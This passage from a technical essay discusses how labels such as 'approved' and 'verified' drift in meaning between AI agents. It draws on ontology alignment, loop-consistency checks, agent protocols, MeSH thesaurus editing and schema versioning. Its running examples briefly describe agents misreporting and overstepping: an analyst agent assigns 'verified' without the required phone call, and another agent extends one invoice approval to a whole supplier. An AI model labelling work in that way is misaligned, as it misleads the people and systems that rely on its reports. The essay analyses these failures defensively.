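| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain in points | Explained | News: gain in points | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
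| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 | Too small a gain to tell |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 | 1% |
| Both | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 | 23% |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 | 16% |

Diffused responsibility therefore accounts for most of the gap on the sepsis task but little of it on the news task. Even on the sepsis task the evidence is indirect, because Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. All the models came from Anthropic.

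The safety specification is the closest thing in the study to a published set of shared definitions. It barely affected whether agents tested the program or found harm, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious in their own parts. It may also have given them an overall goal missing from their separate instructions, or a common understanding of which patients counted as high-risk. Only that common understanding would be a benefit of shared definitions, and the study doesn't separate its effect from the other two.

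Definitions probably have a modest effect here. The whole specification added 15.2 points on the sepsis task, but only 5.4 points to a team that already had a safety lead. The average also depends heavily on one model, since the specification alone added 53.5 points with Mythos Preview but between 5 and 16 with the other four.

A team of different models might benefit more. All nine agents in each team ran the same model, so they probably already understood words such as "high-risk" in much the same way. An experiment could give some mixed teams only the definitions and others only the appeal to caution, then compare how their coders class the same patients.

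## Matching one component's labels to another's

The planner, the gateway and the bank in the payment system each use their own label for a payment that may go ahead. Whoever connects them has to decide which labels correspond, and often records that decision only in a few lines of code or a prompt. Database and ontology researchers treat this matching as a separate task, called ontology alignment or ontology matching, and have compared programs for it in public contests since 2004.

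### What a correspondence contains

An alignment is a set of correspondences between two vocabularies. (The word has nothing to do here with aligning AI with human values.) A correspondence has four parts: a term from one vocabulary, a term from the other, the relation between them, and a confidence score. One might read:

(planner's "user-confirmed", gateway's "approved", equivalent, 0.94)

Programs called matchers propose such correspondences. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), which compares computer versions of laws, lists the evidence matchers use. A matcher can compare names, pairing "approved" with "approval_given". It can compare structure, since two terms are more likely to match if their neighbours do, as when both appear beside "rejected" in a list of payment states. It can look for shared instances, which are cases that carry both labels. Some matchers also use the vocabularies'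 logical rules.

A label's name is poor evidence of its meaning if the label may have drifted, because a drifted label keeps its name. It is better to compare how the components label the same items. Suppose the company compares two components on the same 1,000 payments. The planner marks 800 of them "user-confirmed". The gateway marks the same 800 "approved", along with 50 that only a language model reviewed. A common measure of agreement is the number of payments with both labels divided by the number with either, which here is 800/850, or 0.94. This score is high despite the 50 payments on which the labels differ, which matter most to a company that requires a person's confirmation.

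Language models can also match labels. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* describes a 2024 study in which Macilenti and colleagues applied a prompting method from public benchmarks to a larger, unpublished alignment. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed where one term was broader than the other. They blamed the number of possible pairs and the broader and narrower terms. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and an agent system may have only a few dozen labels, so the number of pairs should be less of an obstacle. Broader and narrower terms are still a concern. For example, "approved" is broader than "user-confirmed".

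### Exact, close, broad and narrow matches

A matcher that can only mark two terms as equivalent cannot record this difference. SKOS, a W3C format for thesauri and similar vocabularies, has more ways to relate terms. The table shows four relations from the *SKOS Reference*, with examples from the payment system.

| Relation | What it states about the second term | Example | Effect of replacing the first label with the second |
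|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | It can replace the first in a wide range of uses | "user-confirmed" and "confirmed-by-user", assigned by the same rule | None |
| Close match | It can replace the first in some uses | Two monitors' "high-risk" labels, which agree on most payments | Some payments get the wrong label |
| Broad match | It is broader than the first | "user-confirmed" to "approved" | The label is still true but less specific |
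| Narrow match | It is narrower than the first | "approved" to "user-confirmed" | The label may report a confirmation that never happened |

W3C defines exact and close matches by how well two terms can replace each other in information retrieval. Someone who searches for "approved" payments can ignore a few "authorised" ones that don't fit, but a payment tool acts on every label it receives. Two labels that match exactly for search may therefore be only a close match for payments.

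The relations also differ in what software may infer from a chain of links. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software may conclude that A exactly matches C. W3C rules this out for close matches to avoid "compound errors", since small differences can add up from link to link. Two broad matches don't imply a third either, although software may still infer that C is somewhere above A in the hierarchy.

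The rule for exact matches permits an inference but doesn't guarantee that the links are correct. A longer chain is more likely to contain a wrong link, much as reading errors build up over several hops.

### How owl:sameAs merges two terms

OWL, the W3C's language for ontologies, has a stronger relation called owl:sameAs, which states that two names refer to the same thing. Everything recorded under either name then applies to both. W3C warns that this is usually the wrong way to link terms from different vocabularies. In its example, using owl:sameAs to link the concept "love" in one vocabulary to "adoration" in another gives each concept both names and makes it part of both vocabularies.

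Linking two SKOS concepts with owl:sameAs merges them into one. If their preferred names differ in the same language, a program could detect the mistake, because SKOS allows a concept only one preferred name per language. W3C adds that such a merge won't always break a rule, and it wouldn't when the concepts share a label whose meaning has drifted. Suppose the planner and the bank each have a label named "approved". In the planner, it means a manager has made a decision, while at the bank it means nobody has objected. After an owl:sameAs link, the merged concept still has one preferred name, so the check passes even though both definitions now apply to it.

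### A loop that merges two labels

Ordinary equivalence links can cause the same damage when several of them form a chain. Suppose the planner has two labels for payments. It assigns "user-confirmed" if a person agreed to the payment and "policy-allowed" if the payment breaks no spending rule. Three teams then add one link each:

1. The planner's "user-confirmed" equals the gateway's "approved", because both show that a payment has passed review.
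2. The gateway's "approved" equals the bank's "authorised", because both let a payment proceed.
3. The bank's "authorised" equals the planner's "policy-allowed", because neither appears on a payment that breaks a rule.

Each link is plausible and matches labels from two different components. Together, the links equate "user-confirmed" with "policy-allowed", so a payment that breaks no rule is treated as if a person had confirmed it.

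The instance scores would not reveal the problem. In the table, each group of payments contains all of the groups above it.

| Label | Payments out of 1,000 | Overlap with the label above |
|---|---|---|
| "user-confirmed" (planner) | 800 | |
| "approved" (gateway) | 850 | 0.94 |
| "authorised" (bank) | 900 | 0.94 |
| "policy-allowed" (planner) | 950 | 0.95 |

The direct overlap between the first and last labels is 800/950, or 0.84. A matcher that accepts every link with an overlap above 0.9 would reject a direct link between them but accept all three links in the chain. The merge would then wrongly mark 150 payments as confirmed by a person.

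Broad matches would have prevented this. Every user-confirmed payment is approved, every approved payment is authorised, and every authorised payment complies with policy. From these links, software could correctly conclude that every user-confirmed payment complies with policy, but not that every payment that complies with policy is user-confirmed.

### Checking every loop

Heng states an exact condition for when a network of translations is free of such contradictions. Let gᵢⱼ be a reversible translation from component i's labels to component j's. The network is consistent if there is one common set of meanings behind all the labels, so that every translation has the form

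gᵢⱼ = hᵢ hⱼ⁻¹

The maps apply from left to right, so hᵢ first turns component i's label into its common meaning, and hⱼ⁻¹ then turns that meaning into component j's label. By the theorem, such a set of common meanings exists exactly when every loop of translations returns each label to its starting value.

One half of the proof is easy. Around a loop, each hⱼ⁻¹ is followed by an hⱼ that cancels it, until nothing is left. The other half supplies a practical check:

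1. Choose enough links to connect all the components without forming a loop. These links are called a spanning tree.
2. Start from one component's labels and carry them along the tree to every other component.
3. For each link outside the tree, test whether its translation agrees with the labels already carried to its two ends.

In the payment system, the tree can run from the planner to the gateway to the bank, mapping "user-confirmed" to "authorised". The remaining link, from the bank back to the planner, should map "authorised" to "user-confirmed" but maps it to "policy-allowed" instead, so the check fails.

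A connected network with V components and E links needs E − V + 1 of these tests, so the number of tests grows no faster than the number of links. For example, ten components that each translate directly to all the others have 45 links and need 36 tests, although the network contains 556,014 different loops.

If the check fails, at least one link on the loop is wrong, but the check doesn't identify which one. Passing shows only that the links agree with each other. If every team that writes a translation to or from the gateway swaps "approved" and "rejected", every loop passes the check and the gateway still handles every payment incorrectly. The theorem also assumes that translations are reversible. If the gateway has one label for two of the planner's, no later translation can recover which of the two the planner used.

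### Why a shared identifier can hide the error

A common shortcut is to map every component's labels to a central list of identifiers and compare the identifiers. Heng argues that this records whether two descriptions are equivalent but discards the translation between them, which is where the error is.

One example is a steel beam one metre long. A design agent records the length in metres and passes it on in millimetres. A fabrication agent converts it to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and a cost agent converts the inches back to metres and gets 1.016. All three records have the same beam identifier, so comparing identifiers doesn't reveal the error.

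The list that assigns identifiers to labels can itself contain the mistake. If the company assigns the identifier PAYMENT-OK to "user-confirmed", "approved", "authorised" and "policy-allowed", every comparison succeeds because the list has already merged two labels that should stay separate. The company could catch this by searching for components with two labels under one identifier, but only if it kept the original labels.

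### Planted errors

Heng tested the idea in three studies, starting with artificial networks. Each link recorded whether two components' values were the same or opposite. He planted 600 errors, each by flipping one link in a loop. Every component and link still looked valid on its own.

| Check | Planted errors found | Average loop checks in a network without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single components, single links or shared identifiers | 0% | 0 |
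| All loops of up to 3 links | 18.3% | 1.1 |
| All loops of up to 4 links | 43.8% | 4.0 |
| All loops of up to 6 links | 66.2% | 14.6 |
| Randomly chosen loops | 94.5% | 4.2 |
| Spanning tree | 100% | 4.2 |

No check raised a false alarm. The 0% and 100% follow from the mathematics, so the study confirms that the method works as proved, but it doesn't measure how often such errors occur. Checking only short loops missed a third of the errors, even with more than three times as many checks as the spanning tree. Checking random loops did much better on average, but it found only 76.7% of the errors in the hardest network and gave no indication of what it had missed.

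### Collisions in public alignments

Heng examined results from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which runs the public contests, to find out whether real matchers make this kind of error. In the OAEI's Conference track, matchers link seven ontologies about academic conferences, which gives 21 pairs and, by the formula above, 15 independent loops.

He looked for collisions, in which a chain of equivalence links makes two terms in one ontology equal even though no single alignment does. OAEI (2025) lists seven matchers that produced usable results in 2025, and five of them had collisions. A typical one equated "Author" with its subclass "Author_of_paper", much as the payment loop merged "policy-allowed" with "user-confirmed". Checking triangles alone would have found 78% of the collisions.

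A second study covered results from 2018 to 2024. Of 45 complete networks, 23 (51%) contained a collision that pairwise checks can't detect, and every year had at least one such network. All 45 link the same seven ontologies, so the rate may not hold for other subjects. It could be lower for agent labels because there are fewer of them, or higher because words such as "approved" and "authorised" are closer in meaning than most terms in an ontology.

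A collision suggests an error but doesn't prove that any particular link is wrong, since an ontology can contain two names for one thing. Heng compared the links with a reference alignment that people had checked. In 2025, 41.7% of the links on colliding chains were missing from the reference, compared with 27.0% of other links. Among the earlier networks, links on colliding chains were missing more often than other links in 21 and less often in 2.

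The pattern is consistent, but the reference is incomplete, so some of the links missing from it may be correct. OAEI's *Details for the crisp reference alignment evaluation for the Conference track* (2025) describes three versions of the reference, and this comparison did not use the main one for 2025. The comparison therefore supports using collisions to decide which links to review first, but it does not support deleting links automatically.

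### Agents that see only one pair

In the third study, Heng asked GPT-6 Sol to choose among proposed links in 40 tasks from the OAEI data, each with a possible hidden collision. An agent that saw all the links at once resolved every collision. He then gave each pair of ontologies to a separate agent call and merged the results. Teams that build agent systems often work this way because each writes only the translations for its own connections.

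The table gives the results. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of accepted links that are correct with the share of correct links that the agents accepted.

| Arrangement | Tasks with a collision left | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Separate agents, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate agents, pairwise check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate agents, check of the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

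The pairwise check never raised an alarm. The network check found all nine collisions and raised no alarms in 20 further tasks without collisions. All 40 main tasks were chosen because they might contain collisions, so 9 in 40 is not the rate to expect from merges in general.

Repair reduced accuracy somewhat. The software sent each faulty chain to every agent with a link in it, and each agent deleted its own link. The agents removed 47 links to resolve nine collisions, when one well-chosen deletion per collision would have been enough. Average F1 fell by only 0.022 across all 40 tasks, but if the other 31 tasks were unaffected, it fell by about 0.10 in the nine that changed. These scores are less certain because the reference is incomplete, and deleting a correct link doesn't lower F1 if the reference omits that link.

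A single agent that received the whole chain could probably choose better, though Heng has not yet tested this. He proves that finding the smallest repair is computationally hard in general, even for networks whose only links are "same" and "opposite". This matters less for a company with three components than for a large network. Deleting a link can still stop payments if an agent relied on it, so a person who knows the labels should probably choose which links to delete.

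### What agent protocols provide for meaning

These checks require someone to write down the correspondences, and agent protocols offer few places to do so. The old agent language FIPA-ACL had one, an optional message field for the ontology that gives the symbols in a message their meaning (FIPA, 2002). Agents could omit the field if everyone already understood which ontology they were using. The standard also warns that sender and receiver may interpret some expressions differently. An agent could reply "not-understood" to a value it didn't recognise, but it would not send that reply if it recognised "approved" and applied the wrong rule to it.

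*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello et al., 2025) objects that the ontology field was only a label, with no mechanism for reconciling two ontologies. FIPA did have a separate specification for ontology services from 1998. A 2001 FIPA work plan proposed reopening it and studying messages that refer to several ontologies.

MCP deals mainly with the form of data. Tools can describe their inputs and outputs in full JSON Schema, a standard language for data formats, according to the AI Alliance's account of MCP's 2026 changes. A schema can require a status to be "approved" or "rejected", but it can't ensure that a producer assigns "approved" only after a manager agrees. Since July 2026, every request has also carried a protocol version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which identifies the version of MCP, not of anyone's labels. A company could name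 its vocabulary in MCP's field for additional metadata, but that would help only if the consumer looked for it.

A2A leaves more room for shared definitions. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and lists inputs and outputs by media type, such as plain text or an image. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". But A2A supports extensions, each with its own specification and unique identifier. According to Aion's *What are extensions*, a "profile" extension can narrow the meaning of existing messages, agents list the extensions they support, and clients opt in with each request. A group of banks could therefore publish a definition of "approved" as an extension. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, but each would have to adopt the extension and follow its definition.

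Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) sampled nine protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* and found two that let agents negotiate schemas while running. Agents using these protocols still have to agree on what the fields mean.

### A handshake for shared definitions

Fleming and colleagues propose a protocol layer for this purpose. Two agents first list the vocabularies they support, with version numbers, and choose one they share. Software then checks each message against that vocabulary and requests any missing or ambiguous details before the agent acts, much as Reid and colleagues' travel-booking agent did when it received a form.

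They compared this with two simpler approaches on ambiguous requests. In one, the agent guessed, and in the other, it decided for itself whether to ask a question in ordinary language.

| Requests and model | Guess | Ask in ordinary language | Shared schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight bookings, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
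| Flight bookings, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

The shared schema beat guessing by 13 to 72 percentage points, but it beat asking questions, which most agents can do, by only 5 to 13 points. On flight bookings, it also needed just one model call per request instead of about three.

A further test with Claude Sonnet kept the procedure but hid the schema's list of possible meanings from the model. Accuracy on general questions dropped from 51% to 35%, close to guessing. On flight bookings it stayed at 72%, probably because a model can detect that a request is missing an airline without seeing a list of airlines. Definitions therefore help most when recognising an ambiguity takes specialised knowledge, as it may with "approved". These results come from single runs in which a program answered every question correctly, so accuracy would probably be lower in real conversations.

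The experiment also tested vague or incomplete requests, which differ from drift. The handshake could detect a planner using version 1 of a vocabulary while the bank uses version 2, as happened with the definitions in Chethan's factory. It would miss an analyst that agrees to the current version and then assigns "verified" by a looser rule. MCP's July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, so agents using MCP would have to name the agreed vocabulary in each request or keep track of it themselves.

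### Whether formal vocabularies are worth the cost

A detailed formal vocabulary makes adoption harder for every new participant, so developers have good reason to be cautious about using one. Besides FIPA-ACL, Yuan and colleagues cite OWL-S, a formal language for describing web services. Few people adopted it because it was complex, its ontologies took a lot of work to maintain, and it fitted poorly with ordinary software interfaces. Sander and colleagues cite a related argument from the designers of Agora, a newer protocol, that no protocol can be fully versatile, efficient and easy to adopt at once.

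Translating directly between components also has drawbacks, though they are less visible. If ten components translate directly to one another, the company has 45 alignments to maintain, and a change to one component's labels affects nine of them. With a central vocabulary, it has ten, and the same change affects one. Heng notes that a central vocabulary also removes the loops, so checking each connection separately is enough to rule out contradictions between them. Each connection must still be correct, and the central vocabulary needs enough terms to distinguish "user-confirmed" from "policy-allowed".

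Language models have probably made the matching itself easier, since one agent with a full view resolved all 40 of Heng's conflict tasks. Someone still has to decide what "approved" should mean, but this is manageable if the company only defines labels that let a component skip a precaution, such as "verified", "approved" and "non-destructive". OWL-S and similar projects tried to describe far more than this, so their failure is weak evidence against a vocabulary of a dozen terms.

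For such a small vocabulary, most of the work comes after the first version. When the analyst's team dropped the phone call from its rule for "verified", the label kept its name and all its links to other labels, so every loop would still have closed. Only someone who compared the new rule with the written definition would have known that the correspondences were out of date.

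## How thesaurus editors keep terms stable

Thesaurus editors routinely compare how people use a term with its written definition. A thesaurus in this sense is a controlled vocabulary for labelling and finding documents. One of the largest is Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which the US National Library of Medicine revises every year and uses to label articles in its MEDLINE database. At each revision, the library also has to decide what to do with millions of articles it labelled under the old rules.

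### The parts of an entry

The international standard for thesauri, ISO 25964, separates a concept from the terms that name it. Editors choose one preferred term for each concept, and the other names point to it. In the payment company's vocabulary, someone who looked up "account confirmed" might find "USE verified". Dextre Clarke's *Thesaurus (for information retrieval)* states that each preferred term may have only one meaning, although that meaning can be very broad.

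Editors help define a concept by linking it to broader, narrower and related concepts (tagged BT, NT and RT). Where names and links aren't enough, they add a scope note on what the term covers and excludes. ISO (2011) also provides a tag for history notes, which record when a term or its use changed.

Separating concepts from terms lets editors rename a concept without changing its meaning. It also lets them change a concept while keeping its term, but the term will then drift unless they also deal with the records already labeled with it.

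### What each change does to old records

The table shows six editing operations. The retired label comes from the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Annual MeSH Processing for 2025* (2024), and the other examples come from an older National Library of Medicine guide.

| Operation | Example from MeSH | Effect on articles already labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Abdominal Fat", new in 2006 | None. Older articles keep "Adipose Tissue" |
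| Rename | "Pineal Body" became "Pineal Gland" in 2003 | All of them get the new name, and searches for the old one still work |
| Narrow | "Pneumocystis carinii", redefined in 2004 | They move to the broader label "Pneumocystis" |
| Split | "Shrimp", divided in 2003 | They move to "Decapoda (Crustacea)", and editors then give some a more specific label |
| Merge | Five kinds of review became "Review" in 2004 and 2005 | A search for any one kind now finds all reviews |
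| Retire | "Technical Report", discontinued in 2025 | They keep the label, but new articles don't get it |

An old record may lack a new label only because it predates the label, so the absence is hard to interpret. Before "Abdominal Fat" became a label, a search for the phrase found 5,573 articles with MeSH labels, and none of them received the new label. The library does occasionally add new labels to old records. When it introduced "Scoping Review" in 2025, it planned to relabel suitable articles back to 2020.

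A rename is safe only if the meaning stays the same. In 2025, MeSH renamed concept D000024 from "Abortion, Criminal" to "Abortion, Illegal", according to Jagiellonian University's *ZMIANY w MeSH w 2025* (2025). The 2026 revision added 160 main terms and changed 42. One change, listed in the NLM Technical Bulletin's *NLM Classification 2026 Winter Edition Now Available* (2026), renamed "Conscious Sedation" to "Procedural Sedation". The new name could also cover deeper sedation, so a reader has to check the scope note to see whether the meaning changed too.

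Narrowing a term is the operation most like drift, because the name stays the same while the rule for applying it changes. For example, biologists had given the form of *Pneumocystis* that infects humans its own name, so "Pneumocystis carinii" no longer fit many older articles. Moving all the older articles to the broader label lost some detail but mislabeled none of them.

Searches can drift even when the editors handle the records well. In 2004, the editors relabelled articles from "Tonometry" to "Tonometry, Ocular", which concerns pressure in the eye, and redirected searches for "Tonometry" to "Manometry", the measurement of pressure in general. A saved search for "Tonometry" would keep running but return different articles, much as the planner kept running after the rule for "verified" changed. By contrast, the editors removed "Shrimp" from MeSH because it was ambiguous, so a search for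 it no longer matches any MeSH label.

Relabelling old records in bulk can create false labels. In 2004, the library replaced "Blacks" with "African Americans" on every article, because most concerned the United States. It added a broader label to articles that also carried the name of another country, but left "African Americans" on them. Likewise, a replacement that is right for most payments could be wrong for the few that lose money.

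### Identifiers that nobody reuses

The OBO Foundry, a group that sets principles for more than a hundred biomedical ontologies, gives each term a numerical identifier as well as a name. Editors who retire a term keep its identifier and never give it to another concept. In the Gene Ontology, for example, GO:0000005 once meant "ribosomal chaperone activity". The editors retired it because it described a class of gene products and a process, whereas terms in that part of the ontology should describe molecular functions. The entry still exists, with "obsolete" in front of its name, so a researcher who finds the number in an old dataset can look up what it meant.

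OBO entries can also direct users to other terms with the tags "replaced by" and "consider". Software can substitute a "replaced by" term automatically, but a person should choose among "consider" terms. GO:0000005 lists only "consider" terms, including "ribosome biogenesis", because no single term covers everything it did.

### How consistently trained people use the same terms

Even a carefully edited entry doesn't make people use a term in the same way. Researchers measure this by having two indexers, the people who label documents, work on the same document. Hooper's measure of their consistency is

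C = T / (A + B − T)

where A and B are the numbers of terms the two indexers chose and T is the number they have in common. The overlap score for "user-confirmed" and "approved" used the same calculation.

*Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency* (Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, 2011) gives an example in which one indexer chooses three terms and another chooses four. Both choose "librarianship", which counts as 1. One also chooses "biomedical journals" and the other "scientific journals", which are close enough to count as 0.5. Their consistency is 1.5/(3 + 4 − 1.5), or 27%.

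Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva made three versions of a vocabulary for information science. They had 54 students and nine professional indexers label three abstracts, with each person using one version.

| Version | Consistency among students | Consistency among professionals |
|---|---|---|
| List of terms and synonyms | 34.2% | 55.7% |
| Thesaurus with broader and narrower terms | 26.5% | 31.3% |
| The same thesaurus with a scope note for every term | 31.9% | 23.7% |

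Students were slightly more consistent with scope notes, while professionals were less consistent. Only three professionals used each version, and none had seen the vocabulary before, so the differences may reflect the people more than the notes. Some of the disagreement was probably about which topics in an abstract mattered rather than what the terms meant. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that scope notes reduce consistency, but consistency stayed below a third even when every term had a note.

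An agent usually has an easier task than an indexer, since it picks one of a few values instead of several terms from thousands. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) reproduces figures from a 1983 study of 760 MEDLINE articles which suggest that choosing from a short list helps. Consistency between indexers was 48.2% for main headings but 74.7% for "checktags", a short list of mandatory labels for details such as species, sex and age group. If both indexers choose equally many tags, 74.7% means they share about 86% of them, so roughly one tag in seven still differs.

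Some labels are also much clearer than others. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library's indexers missed only about 3% of randomized controlled trials and wrongly applied that label about 5% of the time. But 46.7% of the articles labelled "Adaptive Clinical Trial" did not use that design, partly because indexers sometimes labelled an article by the larger trial it belonged to. An agent made a similar mistake when it moved Hartwell's approval from one invoice to the whole supplier.

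Definitions often fail to distinguish a term from similar concepts. Smalheiser and colleagues point out that the MeSH definition of "Case Reports" doesn't separate them from case series, which usually cover more patients, and that indexers label many case series as case reports. They also cite a finding that 26.8% of articles labelled "Overdiagnosis" were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment. An entry that names the concepts likely to be confused with the term might prevent some of these errors.

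### An entry for "verified"

Suppose the payment company discovers in June that the analyst has been assigning "verified" without a phone call. It restores the original rule and adds a new label, "details-matched", for the quicker check. Its entry for "verified" might read as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PAY-0007 |
| Preferred term | verified |
| Other names | account confirmed, supplier-verified |
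| Broader term | account-checked |
| Related term | details-matched (PAY-0019) |
| Definition | The supplier has confirmed this account number outside the email thread |
| Scope note | Assign after an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already in the register and the supplier has read out the account number. Attach the reference of the call. The label applies to one account, not to the supplier or an invoice |
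| Exclusions | A valid format or matching name (use "details-matched"); confirmation by email; an account number typed by an employee; a completed transfer |
| Permitted use | The planner may pay a new account. The label does not approve an invoice or raise a payment limit |
| History note | Introduced 5 January 2026. From 2 March to 7 June, the analyst also assigned it to accounts that had only a valid format and a matching name. Original rule restored 8 June |
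| Replacement rule | Change "verified" to "details-matched" on accounts labelled from 2 March to 7 June, unless the record has a call reference. If the definition changes, retire PAY-0007 and issue a new identifier |

The exclusions come from mistakes the company has already made or could easily make. The "permitted use" field isn't a standard part of a thesaurus entry, but it would help the planner's developers notice if they started using the label for something else. An auditor who finds "verified" on an account from April can learn from the history note that the label may not mean a phone call.

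The replacement rule gives doubtful accounts the weaker label, as the MeSH editors did with *Pneumocystis*. This will be too strict for suppliers that staff phoned without recording the call, but staff can correct the label by calling again.

### Who edits MCP's hints

The four tool hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also have a group that reviews changes to them. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers announced that a Tool Annotations Interest Group was forming, with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare, Anthropic and other organizations. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at the time.

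| Proposal | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trust and sensitivity annotations | Draft |
| Annotations for governance and user experience | Draft |
| unsafeOutputHint | Proposal |
| secretHint | Proposal |
| trustedHint | Proposal |

GitHub and OpenAI wrote the trust and sensitivity proposal together, after finding gaps when they ran MCP in their own products.

The maintainers suggested questions for judging such proposals. The first is what a client would do differently because of the label, which one maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, had raised as an objection to an early draft of the governance proposal. They also ask whether the label is useful if it comes from an untrusted server, whether it helps a client judge combinations of tools, and whether MCP's metadata field could hold it instead. A company can use that field to try out a label under its own name and return later with evidence.

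These questions mostly concern the consumer. None covers whether two tool authors would give the same tool the same value. The figures on indexers suggest this is worth testing. A label called "trustedHint" would especially need such a test, because "trusted" has many meanings.

The group also plans to discuss whether a tool's responses should include annotations. This could help with the reader agent's mailbox, where a tool with a single set of hints now returns messages from both colleagues and strangers.

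The group has much less control over its labels than the MeSH editors have over theirs. The National Library of Medicine can relabel every article in its database, but the group can't change the hints on tools that other people run. If it redefined "destructive" to mean "irreversible", tens of thousands of existing hints would take on a meaning their authors didn't intend. Adding a separate hint for irreversible actions would avoid this, for the same reason that OBO editors don't reuse identifiers.

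### The Do Not Track signal

The web's Do Not Track signal failed as a permission label because its senders and receivers never agreed on what it meant. From 2011, browsers could send it with each request to ask a website not to track the user. Privacy advocates wanted sites to stop collecting browsing data, while many advertisers were willing only to stop using that data to target ads.

The rule for when to send the signal also changed. In 2012, Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers objected that it no longer expressed a user's choice, and Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from that browser. A W3C working group eventually wrote a definition of tracking, but few sites acted on it, and the group closed in January 2019.

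Do Not Track would have passed the MCP maintainers' first question, because websites had a clear way to act on it. But nothing obliged most sites to do so, and it would have cost them advertising revenue. A host has more reason to act on readOnlyHint, which lets it skip a prompt that users dislike. destructiveHint is the hint most like Do Not Track. It calls for an extra prompt, and most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues studied ignore it.

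Global Privacy Control, a later browser signal, has had more effect than Do Not Track because California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat it as a request not to sell or share personal data. Do Not Track lacked such a rule for the businesses that received it. A company that runs both the components that produce a label and those that read it can set a similar rule by making the "permitted use" field binding on its own developers.

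### Labels that arrive faster than editors can review them

Agents assign labels much faster than people can check them. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that indexing an article by hand took two to three months and cost about $10. The National Library of Medicine couldn't keep up, and since April 2022 an algorithm has done the initial indexing of every MEDLINE article. At $10 each, reviewing the labels on a company's 1,000 payments a day would cost $10,000 a day, and the reviews would come far too late. Editors of agent labels would have to review the rules and a sample of cases.

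Automation can also delay the effect of an editor's decision. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026), the algorithm would keep assigning some 2025 terms for two to three months after the 2026 revision, while the library retrained it. The library planned to correct those articles afterwards. If the payment company's analyst took 60 days to adopt the restored rule for "verified", and 50 payments a day went to new accounts, the planner would make 3,000 such payments under the looser rule, and correcting the labels afterwards would not recover any money sent to a criminal.

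A machine may also apply a term differently from how its editors intended. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues checked 711 articles that the algorithm had indexed in early 2023 and found problems with the labels on 47%. It labelled an article about chronic urticaria, a skin condition, with "Copper", probably because the article abbreviated the condition as "CU". The study did not compare the algorithm with human indexers, and the library replaced the algorithm with a neural network in 2024. Today's language models can read a scope note and would probably avoid such a mistake, so the 47% is not a good estimate of how often they would mislabel a payment.

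A language model can still apply the scope note too loosely or lose it, as the agents tested by Salle and colleagues lost their rules when software summarised their history. The company should therefore use ordinary code to enforce the parts of the entry that don't need judgement. For example, the code could reject "verified" unless the message includes a call reference, then look up the call to confirm that it concerned the same account number.

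## Changing a label's definition without breaking the components that read it

When the payment company restores the original rule for "verified", it can't update the analyst, the planner and the dashboard at the same moment. For a while, some components will follow one definition and some the other. *Proto Best Practices*, a guide to Google's widely used Protocol Buffers message format, begins by warning that clients and servers never update at exactly the same time, even when their developers try. Programmers who maintain message formats usually handle this with schema versioning, a set of rules about which changes to a format are allowed. Schema versioning prevents many formatting failures and offers useful methods for changing what a label means, but it can't detect most changes in meaning.

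### Backward, forward and full compatibility

Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, offers a registry that stores every version of a schema and checks each new version against earlier ones. The checks depend on which mix of old and new components has to work.

| Type | What has to work | Which side to upgrade first |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | A new consumer reads messages from an old producer | Consumers |
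| Forward | An old consumer reads messages from a new producer | Producers, then consumers once they can no longer receive old messages |
| Full | Both | Either |

By default, the registry checks only backward compatibility, and only against the latest version. Suppose version 1 of the payment message has a text field named "risk", version 2 drops it, and version 3 adds a numeric field named "risk" with a default value. Each change passes the default check, yet a version 3 consumer can't read a version 1 message. A transitive check, which compares a new schema with all earlier versions, would catch this. But version 3 would pass even the transitive check if its "risk" field were text with a new meaning.

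### Defaults and unknown values

The formats Apache Avro and Protocol Buffers identify fields differently. An Avro consumer matches fields by name. It ignores fields that aren't in its schema and fills in a missing field from the schema's default. If there is no default, it reports an error.

Protocol Buffers' binary format identifies fields by number, so developers can rename a field without affecting messages in that format. Reusing a number is dangerous because the message doesn't show which definition the producer used. The *Language Guide (proto 3)* lists leaked personal data and corrupted data as possible results, and calls a parsing error the "best case scenario". Developers should therefore put retired numbers on a reserved list, so that the compiler rejects any reuse. They should also reserve the field's name if they use text formats such as JSON, where the name identifies the field.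 Biomedical ontologies also protect retired identifiers from reuse.

Fields with a fixed list of permitted values, such as "low", "medium" and "high", also need a rule for values missing from the consumer's list. In Avro, the consumer substitutes a default if its list declares one and otherwise reports an error. Before version 1.9.0, it always reported an error. Apache Avro's request *use default to allow old readers to specify default enum value* stated that adding a value always broke old consumers.

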